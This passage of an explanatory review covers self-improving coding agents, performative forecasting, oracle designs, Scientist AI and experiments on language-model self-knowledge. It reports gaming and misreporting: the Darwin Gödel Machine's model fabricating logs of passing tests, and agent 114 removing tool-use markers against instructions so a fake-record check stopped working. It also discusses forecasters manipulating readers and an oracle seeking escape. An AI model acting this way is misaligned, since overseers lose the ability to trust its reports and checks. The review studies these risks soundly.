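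The SWE-bench scores may also be too high. Zhang and colleagues say language models have probably seen SWE-bench in their training data. This would raise the scores of both the first agent and the best one, so it casts more doubt on the 50% than on the improvement from 20%.

### An agent that removed the evidence

The DGM also raised a score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The language model sometimes wrote a record of running and passing tests when it had not run any. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the system's co-developer Sakana AI, explains that these false records became part of the model's input. The agent then went on as if its changes had passed.

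Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for another 150 rounds to see if it could solve this problem. They placed markers in the log whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the model's own text contained the markers, it had imitated a record of using a tool. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding such fakes and using real tools. Agent 96 scored 1.67, and the methods tried in its lineage included deleting the fake records. Agent 114 scored 2 after only two changes, but the second removed the markers, against instructions, so the check could no longer detect fake records.

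The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves. When Zhang and colleagues left it visible, this kind of gaming happened more often. Hiding the code helped, but it didn't make the test reliable. A comment in agent 114's code describes the change as a move to a more structured format, and the agent may not have been trying to game the check. The system would have rewarded the change either way, because it selects for high scores, however they are achieved.

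According to Sakana AI, the researchers caught the problem easily because the archive records every change. That safeguard depends on someone reading the changes, which would be harder with a system that makes thousands of them.

### Later systems that change more of the process

DGM agents can edit their own code but not the archive, the rule for picking parents, or the benchmarks. Later systems change one or more of these parts.

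The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a different rule for picking parents. It scores an agent by how well all its descendants do, because a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate the value from the descendants so far. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore describes the measure as an approximation to the Gödel-machine ideal.

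*Hyperagents* (2026) deals with another assumption behind the DGM, that an agent better at coding will also be better at modifying itself. The assumption is less plausible for an agent whose main task isn't coding. A hyperagent is one program containing both the part that performs the task and the part that writes modifications, and it can edit both.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the test change too, by evolving the evaluators along with the agents. It argues that a fixed test can become too easy to distinguish good agents from better ones, and that agents can learn to exploit its flaws. A new evaluator replaces an old one only after a check against correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator.

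Letting a system rewrite its own proof searcher or test doesn't make a sound and complete test possible. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats a Gödel machine that rewrites its own proof searcher as a single computable process, as long as its searching, its actions and its access to the environment are all computable. The same is true of a system that rewrites its own test. If the process always ends by accepting or rejecting a proposal, then some candidate is bad if the process accepts it and good if the process rejects it, so the process judges that candidate wrongly.

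A more immediate concern is that a self-improving system keeps its mistakes. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies changes to the harness, the code that surrounds a language model and gives it tools. Later versions inherit these changes, so tampering can build up over many rounds. If agent 114's descendants kept its change, they would all pass the check for fake records whether or not they used any tools. The correct answers in the Red Queen system could expose a bad evaluator, but only for the kinds of behaviour they cover.

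## What happens if an AI system is built to leave itself out of its model?

Most of the difficulties so far arise because a system reasons about itself, so a designer might try to build one that doesn't. AIXI leaves itself out because its hypotheses cannot contain it. Other designs leave the system out deliberately, usually to stop it from exploiting its own influence on the world. The drawback is easiest to see in a system that only makes forecasts.

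### Forecasts that change the chances

Suppose a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which so many customers withdraw their money at once that the bank cannot pay them. If the newspaper prints nothing, the chance of a run is 0.2. If it prints a probability p, readers react and the chance becomes 0.2 + 0.7p.

A system that ignores its influence publishes 0.2. Some readers take fright, and the true chance becomes 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34. A self-consistent forecast has to equal the chance that results from publishing it:

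p = 0.2 + 0.7p, so 0.3p = 0.2 and p = 2/3.

This forecast is accurate, but publishing it makes a run more than three times as likely as printing nothing.

The public may also react to a forecast in a way that makes it false. If a traffic service announces that a bridge will be jammed, drivers take another road and the bridge stays clear. If it announces that the bridge will be clear, they all arrive and jam it, so neither definite forecast is correct. A probability may still be correct if drivers react gradually. If announcing a probability p of a jam makes the actual chance 0.9 − 0.8p, then a forecast of 0.5 is correct. But if all the drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is 1/2 or more, and all use it otherwise, no probability is correct. The robot had the same problem with the supervisor who acted on its credence.

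Machine-learning researchers call forecasts of this kind performative. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lender that thinks a customer is likely to default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. When such effects change the data, companies usually retrain their models, and the paper shows that retraining can lead to a fixed point. If the newspaper prints 0.2 for many similar banks, it will find that 34% of them suffer runs. If it then prints 0.34, about 44% will suffer runs, so it prints 0.44, and so on. Each round removes 30% of the remaining distance to the self-consistent forecast, 2/3. The system approaches this forecast without representing its own influence, because the influence shows up in the data.

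Retraining works only under certain conditions, such as when a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the public. If a forecast of p made the chance of a jam 1 − p, a service that first forecast 0.2 would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, although 0.5 would be correct. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such methods, describes a variant that slows retraining to prevent large jumps between successive models.

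### Why a forecaster that knows its influence may misuse it

A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives an honest forecast the best expected score as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If it does, the most honest forecast may not get the best score.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.244 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.222 |
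| 1 | 0.9 | 0.100 |

A system that knows how readers react and minimizes expected error will publish a forecast of 1. This forecast is slightly wrong, but publishing it turns an unlikely run into a nearly certain one, which is easy to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the same concern about oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. If developers judge an oracle on its accuracy, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable.

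Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a better scoring rule would solve the problem. For yes-or-no questions, if there is a known limit on how strongly the public reacts, some rules make the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as we like. But the reward for accuracy has to vary enormously across probabilities. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule achieves this. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen reactions, the best-scoring forecast typically differed from the true probabilities, by an average distance of 0.1.

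An honest forecaster may have to choose between several accurate forecasts. In a version of the bank run that Oesterheld and colleagues describe, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate once published. They suggest training a system to match the chance that its last forecast produced, treating that chance as fixed. This gives the system no incentive to choose one accurate forecast over another. But in the example, a system that starts below 0.6 ends up at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends up at 0.9, so whether the bank is likely to survive depends on an arbitrary starting value.

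Checking the forecasts against the outcomes would not reveal this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape events while its forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from accurate ones. Stable forecasts can also have high error, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which methods that search for stable forecasts arrive at the ones with the highest expected error.

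### An oracle that gains nothing from its readers

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle design removes the reward for influencing people. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes the worst case, in which the oracle has the goal of escaping from its computer and at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it. After the oracle answers, a random draw determines what happens next.

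1. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it.
2. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

If F is the quantity in question and E is the event that nobody reads the answer, the oracle's best answer is the expected value of F given E. An answer can persuade people to release the oracle only if they read it, and the oracle gets no reward when they read it. The oracle may know that it exists and how readers would react, but the design removes its reason to use that knowledge.

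For the bank, this oracle answers 0.2, and the chance becomes 0.34 when people read that answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in a similar setting to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the network learned to predict 6, so the actual profit when people saw the forecast was 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero only when nobody read its answers.

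Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the reader wants to know. A regulator deciding whether to rescue the bank may want to know the chance of a run without any warning, which is 0.2. A customer deciding whether to withdraw money needs to know that the chance is now 0.34.

The automatic process must also be able to score each question when nobody has read the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. Users also must not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, so its forecast would still depend on an oracle's answer.

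### An oracle with no concept of itself

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed removing the system's concept of itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that learns to predict data from the internet and whose model of the world gives its own hardware no special status. It might read that an AI project is running on a supercomputer in Mexico, but it would not conclude that it is that project. Byrnes argued that a system could not engage in manipulation or self-preservation if it didn't know its calculations were happening anywhere in the world.

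To find a cure for cancer, users would ask the system for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years, then try the treatment described. If it worked, newspapers would report on the oracle in Mexico. If users then asked about Alzheimer's disease, the system might describe scientists in Mexico consulting their oracle, and would have to predict its own answer. Since it couldn't simulate itself completely, it would use an approximate model of itself, and its prediction could be wrong. To avoid this, Byrnes suggested asking for a cure found by people without access to any AI oracle.

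A commenter objected that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a strong learner might well build a model of itself. This could happen in the bank example, where the learner's data include printed forecasts and what happened afterwards. From these it can discover that a printed 0.2 leads to a run 34% of the time. If it also finds that the printed number always matches the result of one of its own calculations, it can use that calculation to predict the next printed number, without needing a special label for "me".

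Removing the evidence from the data would be hard. Another commenter had worked for a company that removed personal details from customer records. The records met the legal standard, but the company could still narrow each record down to about three people. Byrnes preferred to block self-knowledge inside the system, for example by keeping facts such as "I wrote 0 into register X" out of its model of the world. The first commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but said "we have no idea how to do this".

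Byrnes withdrew some of his examples of self-unaware systems in response to the comments. His follow-up, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, replaced the proposal, and a later note on it says he is no longer excited about this direction.

### Scientist AI

A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes a more detailed proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Their "Scientist AI" is designed to explain the world instead of acting in it. One part generates theories from data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and ways to affect the world. Their design aims for intelligence, but it leaves out goals and limits the system's actions to answering questions.

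They say the Scientist AI has "no built-in situational awareness", meaning its design gives it no knowledge of what it is or where it is running. In their account, such awareness depends partly on persistent memory, so the system starts afresh with each query and always gives the same answer to the same query. They acknowledge that a hidden agent could still infer its situation from the wording of a query. One safeguard is to avoid mentioning the AI in the query.

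Bengio and colleagues also accept that forecasts can affect events. If several forecasts would each come true once published, even a purely predictive system could in effect choose between them. They propose training the system on a fixed set of data, so that it is never rewarded for changing the world. Users can then ask how likely an event is, assuming someone deletes the answer at once. For the bank, the answer is 0.2, as with the counterfactual oracle. A second copy of the system can estimate whether publishing this answer would cause harm, without changing the answer.

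Counterfactual questions can fail when the assumption contradicts what the system has learned, because probabilities given that assumption are then undefined, as they were for the agent that was certain to take the $5. Training then doesn't favour any answer over another, which a hidden agent could exploit. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the system to reject questions with impossible or extremely improbable assumptions. The exact assumption also matters. They mention asking about a world in which the AI doesn't exist, but removing the AI also removes its electricity use and the work of its staff, so the answer could be wrong for reasons unrelated to publication.

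The objection to Byrnes's oracle applies here too. A comment on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a powerful enough system is likely to form hypotheses about itself, even if it has no hidden goals and all its predictions are accurate. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* says that an AI that can predict the world but not model itself is a philosophically difficult idea.

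Later versions of the proposal depend less on keeping the system ignorant of itself. Bengio told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in an interview that he could have communicated the idea of a non-agentic system better. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), still aims to limit goals and actions while pursuing intelligence. But in the formal version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), the system forecasts the effects of its own published answers, though it should have no stake in them.

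This version requires training to depend only on a fixed dataset and the system's initial assumptions. What happens after people use an answer must not affect training or the choice of later systems. The newspaper would seem to break this rule by retraining on the runs that followed its forecasts. The system would instead have to work out the effect of publication from its general knowledge of banks and readers. It should answer 0.34 if asked how likely a run is when the newspaper prints 0.2. A separate program that people can inspect could try other values and find that 2/3 is self-consistent, or decide to print nothing. The design also includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much.

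Bengio, Richardson and their co-authors prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because such a system would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that this pattern is rare among the systems that training could start from, and that training doesn't reward it. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. They also measure harm by what the system could reasonably have inferred from its data, which may not include enough information about a particular danger. The design requires a process that separates "someone claimed this" from "this is true" throughout the data, but the paper specifies only what that process must achieve and doesn't give a complete algorithm. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification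 and operational controls.

### Approximate self-models

A system can also include only a rough version of itself in its model. People do this when they plan a conversation and imagine themselves saying roughly what a reasonable person would say.

Suppose the newspaper's system guesses that it will print about 0.3, because it has printed similar numbers for similar banks. It then calculates 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.41 and prints the result. The true chance becomes 0.487, an error of about 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the system that ignored its influence. With a guess of 0.6, it would print 0.62, and the true chance would be 0.634. The system never has to simulate itself. The error is always 0.7 times the gap between its guess and the number it prints.

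This works because readers react gradually. It fails when the drivers all change roads at 1/2. A traffic service that expects to print a low number will then predict a jam with certainty, and the drivers who read that prediction will leave the bridge clear.

A rough self-model can also help an agent decide whether to improve itself. An agent can't use its present computer to calculate everything it would work out with a faster one. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), Hibbard proposed that the agent instead learn from experience how valuable its actions are.

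Hibbard's agent calculates the value of each past action from the utilities that followed, giving less weight to later ones. Suppose each step counts half as much as the one before, and the utilities over three steps were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.7. Three steps make up 7/8 of the total weight of an endless future, so the agent divides by 7/8 and records a value of 0.8. It then looks for a program that predicts both its observations and these recorded values, preferring short programs. For its next action, it uses this program to predict the value of each option and chooses the one with the highest value.

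The agent doesn't plan beyond its next action or assume that it will keep its present form. If actions that gave it more memory have led to higher values, it can learn to seek more memory without proving anything about the software that will use it. Hibbard compares this with chess programs, whose playing strength depends on how many moves ahead they search. Someone who knows roughly how the two are related can predict how well an improved program will play before building it.

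The prediction is less trustworthy for a change unlike any the agent has experienced, such as replacing its learning algorithm for the first time. Hibbard's suggestion to define the agent's utility in terms of its model of the world may also be circular, because the agent learns that model partly from values it calculated using its utility. He solves this by calculating utility from the model at an earlier step. Because the model is only approximate, the utility may still differ from what the designers intended.

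Hibbard also argues that an agent in a finite universe could avoid the logical problems of Peano Arithmetic. He cites an estimate that our universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits. If all the agent's quantifiers range over finite collections, a program could in principle check every case. He grants that inaccurate models and limits on memory and speed are more serious problems for real agents. Also, no machine inside such a universe could check all the universe's possible states.

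Learning from recorded values doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate. If Hibbard's agent wrote the newspaper's forecasts, and its utility rose as its squared error fell, its records would include the effects of its forecasts on readers. After printing 1 often enough, it could learn that this forecast gets the best scores, even without a detailed model of itself or an explicit plan to cause a run.

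## How well do current language models predict themselves?

Hibbard's agent learns what its actions are worth from experience, without analysing its own code. If language models know anything about themselves, they must have learned it too. Developers train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The finished model will answer fluently when asked how it would behave in some situation. Researchers have tested whether such answers reflect something specific to that model or only what anyone could know about AI systems.

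### Predicting a single answer

The best-known experiments are in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked each model about the short answer it would give to a prompt. For example, they might ask what the second letter of its answer would be if the prompt were to continue a list of animals. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt in a separate conversation to see what the model actually answered.

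Before fine-tuning, the models predicted themselves about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on datasets it had not trained on. GPT-4o might only have learned its habits from the examples, as another model could, so Binder and colleagues also trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted Llama 3.1 70B with 31.8% accuracy, while Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, also below GPT-4o's accuracy about itself. Even with more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35%, still well below Llama's own.

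In another test, they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer prompts the way Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, without training it on any questions about its new behaviour. Where its answers changed, its predictions of its own answers matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then pick out the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict details of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. The models also lost their advantage in predicting themselves when the question was whether they would change an answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%.

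Beating one other model may also be too easy a test. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a stricter standard, under which a model must be more reliable about itself than any outside method that needs no more computation. In the tests it studied, a simple statistical classifier that used only the numerical codes for the input words did as well as the model itself.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) used a different control. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. The probability a model assigns to each sentence shows directly which one it favours. They compared these probabilities with the models' answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

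If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of a near twin, such as the same model trained from different random starting values. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, either for grammar or for predicting the next word. On the grammar pairs that divided the models, the correlation between answers and probabilities was never above 0.25, even within a single model. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.)

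The two results are compatible, because Song and colleagues did not fine-tune their models to predict themselves, and Binder's models also predicted themselves badly before fine-tuning. But Song and colleagues point out that Binder's control does not measure how similar the two models are. A model might predict itself better than a very different model predicts it, even without special access to itself.

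### Predicting a tendency

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict how they tend to behave across many situations, which is what a developer usually wants to know. It used nine sets of behavioural tests and twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One test measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure from a user. The model then predicted these rates for itself and, for comparison, for "capable AI agents in general".

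| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
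| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

When asked about themselves, the models seem to repeat a rough theory of how AI assistants behave. Asking about "you" mainly makes the answer more flattering. When a high rate would be harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

On some tests, the models behaved so similarly that each had little to know about itself in particular. For example, different models find much the same subjects hard, so other models' scores predict a model's own scores well. But the models also predicted themselves poorly on tests where their behavior differed widely. Some of those tests involve long interactions, which may be hard to forecast from only the opening.

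The three newest models did not show clearly better self-knowledge than the smaller models. On the four tests suitable for comparing them, the newest models' predictions from the exact questions had an average correlation of 0.36, against 0.32 for the smaller models. The newest models did just as well when asked about AI agents in general. The results are uncertain enough that Blandfort and Pawar cannot rule out a small improvement.

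They also repeated Binder's style of training. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting its single answers from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model can predict a property of its next answer from the computation that produces it, but that no single computation contains a rate across hundreds of situations. They have not tested this hypothesis inside a network.

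More specific training may still help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that models became substantially better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their answers after being trained to do so, even on a kind of test that the training left out. It does not claim that the models improved through introspection.

### Why these scores don't test the impossibility theorems

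In their tests, Binder and colleagues recorded each model's behaviour in a separate conversation from its prediction, so the model could not react to the prediction as the contrarian program does. Even a perfect score on these tests would not contradict the theorem that every computable predictor is wrong about some program. Binder and colleagues also note that anyone can find out what a model does with a prompt by running it.

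We could build a contrarian test by asking a model to predict whether it will name an odd or an even number, and then telling it to name the kind it didn't predict. If it follows the instruction, its prediction will be wrong, however well it predicts itself on other tasks.

Models' errors in predicting themselves don't confirm the theorems either, because the theorems concern reasoners that satisfy exact principles. When a model cannot predict the main character of a story it is about to write, this is probably because it has not written the story yet. A model can also say that everything it believes is true without running into the knower paradox, because it does not draw all the conclusions that follow from this. Its self-model can avoid contradiction by being incomplete or wrong.

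Training a model on records of its own behaviour creates feedback, because the training can change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on such records and found that a tendency to answer "yes" shifted by 0.05 in Gemma and 0.27 in Llama. After one round, Gemma was close to a fixed point, where the record a model learned from still describes it after training. They conclude that the retrained Llama partly describes the model it used to be, although its predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74). The newspaper has the same difficulty when it retrains on the effects of its own forecasts. These results don't suggest that a fixed point is impossible, but one round of training may not reach it.

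### Detecting a concept inserted into the network

A model's report about its internal state could be accurate by luck, or because it learned from its training data what such reports usually look like. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic described a way to tell the difference in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He changed the internal state and checked whether the report changed with it. The method, called concept injection, works as follows:

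1. Record the network's internal activity just before it responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. The result is a pattern that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may insert a thought into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the pattern to the network's activity while it answers.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials when it was inserted at the best location and strength. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an inserted thought before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own words. Lindsey also inserted concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The model did not answer "yes" more often, so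 the insertions were not just making it more agreeable.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's side of the conversation, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model said it was an accident. When he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the network's earlier activity, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason for having said it. Its report therefore depended on an earlier internal state, and altering that state could make the report wrong.

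These experiments are good evidence that some reports depend on what happens inside the network. They are much weaker evidence that a model would notice an important state of its own, since it missed about four in five insertions even after an explicit warning. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a follow-up by Macar, Yang and colleagues, again found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Detection was best when the model was playing the assistant it had been trained to be, which suggests that the ability comes largely from the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text.

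### Forecasting success on a task

An agent choosing a plan also needs to know whether it can carry the plan out. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models to estimate their chances of solving 1,140 short programming tasks. They switched off the models' private reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could solve.

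The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model would succeed half the time. A model that thinks its chance is 70% expects to earn 40 cents per contract, but it will only break even on average if it accepts them all. The models' decisions made sense given their estimates of their chances, but those estimates were too high. After a few failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them and roughly broke even.

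For longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems that the Darwin Gödel Machine also attempted. After each step, they asked each of ten models to estimate its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start. The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about the problem.

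The newest models in that study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its scores may not apply to later ones. On the short tasks, Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable, while GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents also misjudged work they had already finished. In the worst case, Gemini predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Agents prompted to look for faults in their work made more accurate estimates but remained overconfident.

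### Forecasting the effects of further training

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested something closer to the robot's judgment of its successor. They gave models a sample of training data and asked how likely fine-tuning on it was to make a particular fault, such as deception or flattery, significantly more common. Then they did the fine-tuning and measured the fault with multiple-choice questions.

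In one version of the test, each model forecast the change in itself. When a case in which the fault became more common is compared with one in which it did not, the models had given the first case the higher probability only 45% of the time. Random guessing would do so half the time. Stronger models forecasting changes in other models scored between 48% and 65%. Chen and colleagues caution that the models predicting themselves were weaker than the other forecasters, so their result may reflect poor forecasting in general rather than a specific lack of self-knowledge.

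A system that did not rely on the model's predictions about itself reached 80%. An AI auditor searched the training data for patterns that might encourage bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined the auditor's findings with how often each fault had appeared in other models after fine-tuning and how common it was in the target model beforehand. For this kind of change, reading the training data was much more informative than asking the model how it would change. But each question covered a single round of fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, which is a small change compared with building a new model.

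Other researchers use the model's internal activity to forecast its behaviour. The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) correctly predicted that an unintended behaviour would appear in one model, but greatly underestimated its rate, predicting 23.2% when the rate after training was 63.4%. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies add-on modules that let a fine-tuned model describe how training has changed it. Such a description could help people decide whether to keep a new version, but it comes too late to help an agent decide whether to create one.
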